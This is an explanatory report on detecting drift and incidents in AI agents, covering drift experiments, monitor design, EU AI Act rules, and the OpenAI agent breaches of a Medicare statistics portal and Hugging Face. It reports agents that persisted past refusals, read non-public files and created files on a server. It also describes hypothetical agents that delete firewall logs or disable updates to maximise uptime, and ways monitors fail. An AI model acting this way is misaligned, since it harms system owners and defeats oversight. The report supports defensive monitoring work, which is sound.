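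The evidence for rising stability is narrower than that for falling accuracy. In the long experiment, Şenol had the budget to complete the repeated attempts only for GPT-4o-mini. Stability also rose for Llama-4 Scout when he replayed the short experiment as a stream that switched from removing replies to keeping them.

### Three tests of early warning

Şenol then asked whether standard detectors, including CUSUM, could have raised the alarm in time. They had to pass three tests and passed none.

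One task was to detect the initial collapse in accuracy. Accuracy began to fall at the first turn of the conversations meant to serve as the baseline, so the detectors had no normal period to learn from. For accuracy, most configurations had no threshold that kept false alarms to 5%. With the other scores, the detectors caught at most 11% of the changes in difficulty that Şenol had scheduled.

Another task was to detect those scheduled changes once correct summaries had removed the collapse. A rule had to raise an alarm within 33 turns if there was a change, and no alarm if there wasn't. Şenol developed the rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to the other two models. A CUSUM chart of accuracy caught the change in 6 of 18 conversations for Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B. A rule based on coherence signalled in 11 of the 18 for Llama and 16 of the 18 for Gemma, but it also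 raised false alarms in 6 of the 12 unchanged conversations for Llama and 3 of the 12 for Gemma.

The remaining test was whether the coherence score, which can be computed without knowing the right answers, triggers an alarm before accuracy does. It is useful as a warning only if it does so for more than one model. With a faster detector that Şenol added later, coherence triggered an alarm first in three of the five GPT-4o-mini conversations where both measures triggered one. It was first in neither of the two such Llama conversations and in one of the seven for Gemma, and was typically 27 turns late for Llama and 10 for Gemma.

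The original monitor's design contributed to the poor results. It averaged 20 turns and then ignored the next 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although the earliest scheduled change came at turn 34. The faster detector, applied to accuracy, caught 13 to 15 of the 18 changes for each model, but it also raised false alarms in 3 of the 12 unchanged Llama conversations. Better engineering can evidently improve a monitor that checks responses against known correct answers, but it would do little for one that tracks stability, because stability moved in the wrong direction.

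### A simulated decline

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports a decline over a longer period, but all its figures come from a simulation of 847 workflows in which groups of agents produce reports, analyse finances or check compliance. The first 20 interactions of each workflow form the baseline. An Agent Stability Index combines 12 measures over a rolling window of 50 interactions, with 1 meaning perfectly stable. The index fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions. Groups that had drifted further completed 51% of their tasks, compared with 87% for stable groups.

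A simulation can show what follows from its assumptions. It is also a good way to test a monitor, because the designer knows when the decline began and can measure how long the alarm takes. But it can't show that real agents decline, or how soon, since the timing depends on how the designer set up the model. Rath's work is a simulation, although *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) calls it an empirical study. Rath's figure of 73 interactions is therefore not a sound basis for deciding how often to re-test an agent. The figure may also partly reflect the choice of window, since a 50-interaction window that excludes the baseline is first full at interaction 70.

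The index has a weakness that needs no simulation to find. Only three of its 12 measures depend directly on whether the agents are right: how well their confidence matches their accuracy (a weight of 0.10), new kinds of error (0.067) and human corrections (0.067). If all three fell to zero while the other nine stayed perfect, the index would be

1 − 0.10 − 0.067 − 0.067 ≈ 0.77.

Rath's rule raises an alarm when the score falls below 0.75, but agents that were consistently wrong could stay above that threshold. A baseline of 20 interactions is also risky if the decline starts early. In Şenol's conversations, most of the accuracy had been lost by turn 20.

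### Scores that track the harm

None of this means that statistical tests are the wrong tool. Xie argues that they suit language models well, provided that the monitored score is linked to validity, safety or task performance. Each completed interaction gives a score Z, which can draw on the prompt, the response and any later feedback. The alarm time is

τ = the first t at which W(Z₁, …, Zₜ) > b,

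where W is a statistic that combines the scores so far, such as a CUSUM total, and b is the threshold. The formula works for any score. If Z measures stability, a well-designed test will promptly detect a change in stability, whatever is happening to accuracy.

Xie distinguishes a model's expressed confidence from validity, which is whether its claims hold up in use. The scores Xie suggests include human corrections and agreement with outside feedback. For the pump agent, these could be the share of bookings that a planner changes and how often the remaining pumps failed to meet demand during a booked outage. The planner's changes can be counted the same day, but they also become rarer if the planner stops checking, which would look like an improvement. The shortfalls are stronger evidence, but they are known only after the outage, when the harm may already have happened.

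After an alarm, earlier estimates of the agent's reliability may no longer hold, and the operator may have to make new ones. Xie's paper is a discussion without experiments, so it supports the principle but doesn't show that a good score exists for any particular agent.

### Control charts for groups of agents

Helm and colleagues built a control chart for groups of agents that learn from one another. At each step, the monitor asks every agent the same questions and converts the answers into embeddings. It measures the distances between all agents' answers across all time steps and compresses them into a single number for the group's state. A Shewhart chart then tracks this number, with limits set from a reference window.

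The main simulation used five GPT-4o-mini agents and 50 questions, 40 with fixed answers and ten with answers that changed over time. The fixed limits that flagged legitimate learning were based on steps 100 to 300, and the adaptive limits were based on the latest 200 steps.

Another experiment compared agents with two kinds of memory. Some stored a new answer only if they judged that they had none, so their knowledge went out of date. Their accuracy on the changing questions fell to about 20%, no better than chance, while they stayed nearly perfect on the fixed ones. Agents that kept updating their memory did much better on the changing questions. A chart would have nothing to flag in the outdated group, because the number it tracks settled at a constant value, while the healthier group's number kept moving. This matches Şenol's pattern, since the chart measures how much the answers change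 and not whether they are right.

The chart also doesn't show which agent caused a shift. The published version calculates the group's number from the whole recording, so a live version would need a fixed scale from an earlier reference period.

### Test tasks with known answers

An operator who can't check every live answer can regularly give the agent tasks with known answers. Helm and colleagues' outdated agents would have passed a test made up only of fixed questions. The test therefore needs some questions whose answers change, such as which pumps are out of service today, with the correct answers taken from the plant's database.

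The test also has to include the agent's current history and memory. Testing a fresh copy would show whether the supplier's model has changed but would miss the kind of decline Şenol found. The safest way is to copy the live agent with everything it has accumulated, connect the copy to simulated tools, run the tasks and then delete the copy. This keeps test answers out of the live agent's memory.

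A few tasks are not enough. Şenol derives the smallest drop in accuracy that a simple threshold can reliably detect:

δ = (z₁₋α × σ₀ + z_β × σ₁) ÷ √n.

Here n is the number of answers, α the false-alarm rate, β the desired chance of detection, and z the matching value from the normal distribution. Each answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the standard deviation of that score is σ₀ before the drop and σ₁ after it. With 80% accuracy at the start, a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, the smallest drop detectable from 20 answers in one conversation is about 24 percentage points. Pooling 20 answers from each of six conversations lowers this to 10 points, and pooling 20 from each of 18 conversations lowers it to 5.

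Repeated checks make a drop harder to detect. In Şenol's simulations of the actual detectors, a drop had to be about 50 points to be detected in one conversation, 20 in six pooled conversations and 10 in 18. In the recorded data, a CUSUM chart of accuracy over groups of six conversations detected all three patterns of scheduled change for both Llama and Gemma. It also raised a false alarm in one of the four unchanged groups, but four groups are far too few to confirm a false-alarm rate of 5%.

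Suppose the pump agent normally fails 5% of its test tasks, and staff run 85 tasks every week and investigate if ten or more fail. If the results are independent, an agent that has not declined will trigger an investigation in about 1% of weeks, or once in two years. If the failure rate rises to 15%, staff have an 84% chance of detecting the change in any given week. If it rises only to 10%, the chance is 34%, and detection takes about three weeks on average. Such tests cover only the kinds of mistake their designers anticipated, and staff would not have learned about the chlorine drums from them unless somebody had included a stock count.

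### Drift under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require some suppliers to track such changes. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include certain uses in critical infrastructure. Arthur Cox, a law firm, reports that the date when the rules start to apply to these uses has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendment that moved the date entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A supplier may classify a listed system as not high-risk if it performs only a preparatory task and poses no significant risk of harm, so the strictest rules might not apply to an agent that summarises maintenance records.

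For high-risk systems, Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs that allow the system's actions to be traced, Article 15 requires accuracy and robustness, and Article 72 requires monitoring after the system goes on the market. The system must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market and again after any "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the original assessment did not foresee or plan and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Anyone other than the supplier who makes such a change takes on the supplier's duties, so a water company that reconfigures an agent it bought could become its legal provider.

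The definition works best for changes that happen on a specific date. CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, leaves open whether a supplier's replacement of the underlying model meets it. The answer depends partly on whether the original assessment anticipated the update. Article 43(4) also exempts changes in systems that keep learning, if the supplier determined and documented those changes in advance. This gives suppliers a reason to describe expected changes broadly, which would spare them later assessments but leave more room for drift. The European Commission was still preparing its guidelines when CERRE published its paper in June 2026.

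Nannini and colleagues regard an agent's learning within a conversation and looking up documents as normal operation, provided that the supplier foresaw, tested and documented them. They find memory that persists between sessions and slowly changes what the agent does the hardest case to classify, because there is no single modification to assess. EU product law developed the concept of modification for separate software updates.

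A decline like the one in Şenol's experiment might not count as a modification, since nobody changed the model or the software, but it could still breach the accuracy requirement. If the supplier had tested only short conversations, the original assessment would not have covered performance at turn 100.

Nannini and colleagues recommend saving dated snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and policies, comparing its behaviour with the assessed baseline, and setting thresholds that trigger a new review. If the agent fails its test tasks in June, staff can run the same tasks on the snapshots from March, April and May to find out roughly when the decline began, even if no alarm went off at the time. The researchers also argue that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace may not lawfully go on the EU market. They wrote in April 2026 and treated the requirements as already binding, but for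 critical infrastructure the argument will matter from December 2027.

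## Incidents with agents in live systems and how they came to light

Snapshots and weekly test tasks are suited to detecting a decline over weeks or months, but are little help when an agent does harm in a single step. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website of Services Australia, which administers the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, and nobody noticed for almost two months.

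### The Medicare statistics portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November 2026. The agent was an internal OpenAI system that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body, but failed. It then retrieved public and non-public data from the government's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service.

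OpenAI later told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. It found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. Officials rated the impact as low, so the case matters mainly because it took so long to come to light.

| Event | Australian eastern time | Time since the previous event |
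|---|---|---|
| The agent opens non-public files | 19 June, between about 4 and 5 am | – |
| OpenAI's security team has the incident on record | 12 August at the latest | 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September, 2.42 am | 29 days |
| Agency staff find the email | 11 September, 2.12 pm | 35.5 hours |
| The agency takes the portal offline | 15 September, 6 pm | 4 days |

It was still 18 June in the United States when the agent got in, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) gives that date. The time difference probably also explains why Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August.

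OpenAI sent its email to an address where the public can report security flaws. Infobae, citing Reuters, reports that staff check it once a day, so the check on 10 September apparently missed the message. The email was in effect a true alarm, with an explanation and an offer of supporting evidence, but the portal was shut down more than five days after it arrived, partly because of a weekend. An automatic alarm at 4 am about one unusual visitor would have given staff much less information.

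### Who noticed, and from which records

OpenAI found the incident in its own records. The Straits Times reports that the company was reviewing training incidents after learning that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a US technology firm. According to Information Age, the review covered billions of evaluation and training runs.

A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not emailed the agency. He said OpenAI had waited to understand more of the facts, and had learned to notify people even with partial information. No law required it to notify anyone. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that both OpenAI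 and its competitor Anthropic acknowledged that notification was at their discretion.

Services Australia had records too, but the released correspondence mentions them only after the email arrived, when staff checked the logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI described. The agency therefore presumably still had some trace of the June visit in September. It is unknown whether that trace could have set off an alarm at the time of the visit.

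Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised in September that the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). On 10 November the government published and accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. They include considering mandatory, time-limited reporting of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents. The government withheld the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which cites the Guardian. The public therefore still doesn't know whether the portal had a baseline, whether somebody dismissed an alarm, or whether nobody was monitoring it. Services Australia helped carry out the review, which is a reason to want an outside account as well.

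In 2024, national auditors had found the agency's preparations for cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). The Australian National Audit Office records that the agency agreed to ten recommendations. The audit is weak evidence about June 2026, because it was two years old by then and concerned incident management in general.

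### What the portal's operator could see

Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) points out that the portal was meant to let researchers, journalists and anyone else get health statistics anonymously. So its operator had no account to monitor and no history for the agent. A traffic baseline on a control network compares a machine with its own past behaviour, but the portal's operator could compare the agent's visit only with other people's visits.

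Some of the agent's behaviour was probably unusual even for an anonymous visitor. Albanese said the agent ran into clear barriers and kept looking for a way past them, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian report based on Reuters. An operator can count refused requests, but it is unclear how many the portal refused, since the agent had already failed at the Institute of Health and Welfare. Services Australia could not have counted refusals on another agency's website unless the two shared logs.

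Refusals are also a noisy signal. Suppose the portal gets 5,000 visits a day, and one harmless visit in 200 runs into several refusals because of an old bookmark or a badly written download script. An alarm for repeated refusals would then go off falsely 25 times a day, or about 9,000 times a year. If a visit like the agent's happened once that year, staff would have to pick it out from all those false alarms. The time of the visit would not help much, because a public website also gets overnight visits from other countries and automated programs.

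The test file was a much clearer signal. Visitors to a statistics portal have no reason to create files on its server, so the normal number is zero. A written rule could flag any new file that isn't part of a scheduled software update. It would need no learned baseline and raise few false alarms. Services Australia might then have known about the visit the same morning instead of twelve weeks later. The rule might not have prevented the harm, because the agent may have read the internal files before it created its own; the published timeline doesn't show the order.

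### What the developer could see

Unlike the portal's operator, OpenAI knew that the visitor was an AI agent, what its task was and what it had done in the run. A reviewer with that record could easily see that creating a file on a government server goes beyond looking up medical spending.

OpenAI has not disclosed whether it had a baseline for such runs in June. A learned baseline might not have helped with the early part of the run. Agents often meet errors and refusals, and their developers usually want them to try another source, so persistence would be part of normal behaviour. The portal was also a sensible place to look for Medicare statistics, and a list of permitted websites could well have included it. The abnormal part was what the agent did there, so a monitor would have had to examine the content of its actions.

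Detecting incidents with alarms that people investigate is hard because there are so many runs. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.001% of a billion runs would raise 10,000 false alarms. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. If each organisation's incident were a single run and the detector caught them all, about 1% of the alarms would be true.

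OpenAI has used AI models for much of the sorting. Information Age reports that the company's wider review covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 dedicated graphics processors and costs more than US$500,000 a day. The Straits Times reports that the review goes back to November 2025.

A developer can tolerate many more false alarms if the response is to stop the run, because nobody depends on a particular training run finishing, whereas a power grid depends on the agent that balances it. If a detector wrongly stopped 0.1% of a billion runs, the developer would lose only a thousandth of the work, but no staff could investigate a million alarms. An automatic stop can therefore use a much lower threshold than an alarm that goes to a person, and it can take effect before the next step.

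Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, and that an alarm goes off if they misuse the internet. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he credited this system with a warning to the New South Wales government about another incident within 48 hours. Infobae reports that an agent in that incident had accessed a research database at the state's crime statistics office. The new monitor evidently shortened the delay a great deal, but the agent still got into the database. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the 48 hours ran from the access or from its discovery.

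Anthropic searched its own records after the Hugging Face breach. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar cases on Australian government websites. How reassuring this is depends on the share of such cases the search would catch, which he did not give in the published testimony. If there were three cases and the search had a 50% chance of catching each one, it would have a one in eight chance of finding none (0.5³ = 0.125).

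### Hugging Face noticed first

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and data, not a utility. The breach there in July 2026 is relevant because Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) give the main dates. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

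OpenAI announced this the next day and thanked Hugging Face for its "partnership". Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, quotes the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who objected to the word because Hugging Face had found the attack on its own. OpenAI published a 38-page technical report on 26 August. MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026) lists the security company CrowdStrike and two AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, as participants in the investigation.

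| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of the known activity | About an hour | About three days |
| Did the victim find it unaided? | Apparently not | Yes |
| From the start until the victim knew | 84 days | At most 5 days |
| From the start until the developer knew | 54 days | 9 days |

The longer attack probably gave Hugging Face more to notice, though the two organisations differ in many other ways. The developer's delay also fell from 54 days to nine when it had a victim's report. Hugging Face could see that somebody had broken in but not who. OpenAI had the agents' records but apparently did not connect them with the attack until after the disclosure. Combining the two kinds of record solved the case in four days.

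The same disclosure prompted OpenAI to review past runs, which led to the Medicare discovery. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, the Australian files might have gone undiscovered for longer.

It is unclear from press accounts which of Hugging Face's records revealed the attack or whether a baseline was involved, so it is hard to judge whether an alarm could have come before the harm. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has analysed the agents' activity. According to iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise*, the alliance advises defenders to treat malformed commands as routine noise from agents and to pay closer attention to output that a model has invented or that has leaked from its reasoning, which is unusual. This distinction would reduce false alarms. But the alliance acknowledges that its observations may not hold for future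 attacks, as models improve or experienced people direct them, so a baseline built around this attack could miss more skilful ones.

### Harm done in a single step

With the worn pump and the drifting forecaster, weeks passed between the first sign of trouble and the damage. But an agent can open a file in one step, and an alarm triggered by that step comes too late to prevent it. The monitor has to react to something earlier or delay the step until a person or another program has checked it.

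Refused attempts are one kind of earlier sign, though there are none to detect if the agent succeeds at its first attempt. If each refusal has an independent 20% chance of raising an alarm, five refusals give a 67% chance of at least one alarm. That figure is somewhat optimistic, because a detector that misses one refusal will often miss the next for the same reason.

The warning also has to arrive in time for somebody to act. The known activity on the Medicare portal took place within about an hour, before dawn. Services Australia has a security operations centre that is staffed around the clock, so it could in principle have responded quickly, but the agency took about a day and a half just to find an email. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. They recommend protocols that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves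 unexpectedly, and that organisations prioritise reviews of cases in which a safeguard was triggered or a person denied an action. A developer could cut off a research agent's access to a website after the third refusal. Some harmless research would fail as a result, but that seems a minor drawback.

OpenAI also plans to look for earlier signs. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that the company will isolate its test environments, restrict their internet access and use more computing power for chain-of-thought monitoring, which means checking the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. If an agent writes down a plan to get round a refusal, a monitor can stop it before the first attempt. This monitoring is less reliable when the written reasoning doesn't match what the agent does, but the restrictions on internet access apply whatever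 the agent writes.

### Logs that look legitimate

OpenAI's agents acted without permission from either the portal or Hugging Face. But an operator's own agent can cause harm using permissions it already has, in which case there may be no refused access requests to count.

ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a hypothetical scenario in which an organisation lets an agent approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid friction, the organisation grants the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Other agents come to rely on its output. An intruder then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can now change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and detection is delayed because the audit logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work.

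The agencies don't say whether the organisation in the scenario had a baseline. The intruder's payments would probably have matched a baseline that covered only the agent's account, tools and working hours. Network monitoring might also have missed the payments, because they would have come from the agent's usual machine.

A baseline of the amounts would be better but slow to reveal small changes. Suppose the agent pays one supplier's invoices, which average A$8,000 with a standard deviation of A$1,600, and the intruder adds A$400, or 0.25 standard deviations, to each. Based on the run lengths given for the maintenance forecaster, a CUSUM chart would need 139 invoices on average to detect the shift, by which time the organisation would have lost about A$55,600. The chart would not detect a single false payment of A$8,000, because that amount equals the average.

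Accountants have long compared each invoice with the agreed price and the quantity delivered. This comparison would expose the extra A$400 on the first invoice and the single false payment, which matches no delivery. In this scenario, however, the intruder can also change the contracts, so an invoice at the inflated price would match the altered contract. The comparison therefore needs a copy of the contract that the agent cannot edit and delivery records from someone else.

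Having a person approve every change to a contract would be simpler. An organisation that pays hundreds of invoices a month may change only four or five contracts, so the reviews would take little time, and the harmful step could not happen without approval. This would not stop a false payment to an existing supplier, so the organisation would still need the delivery check. The agencies recommend limiting permissions to what each task requires and having a person approve high-stakes actions.

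They write that detection models tuned to normal behaviour are ineffective against an impostor until a confirmed anomaly surfaces, which is a stronger claim than the scenario justifies. It is fair for a model of the agent's logged activity, but the intruder doesn't control the deliveries or the contract copy, so these would still reveal the fraud.

Another of their hypothetical cases involves an agent that installs security updates and has write access to the whole file system. A malicious insider who does not work in IT asks it to apply an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. Deleting the logs is a single permitted step, and it destroys records that investigators would need later. Services Australia could check its logs three months after the breach, but this organisation could do so only if it had kept a copy that the agent could not access. A rule that only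 IT staff may give the agent instructions would have blocked the request.

The agencies also describe an agent that nobody has attacked, but that disables security updates because they require restarts and its goal is to maximise uptime. A baseline of uptime would show only an improvement. The useful alarm is a written rule that detects missing updates, such as one that fires when a machine that normally gets monthly updates has had none for 35 days. A slow alarm may be good enough here because, although the agent can disable updates in a single step, the damage comes only when somebody exploits a flaw that an update would have fixed.
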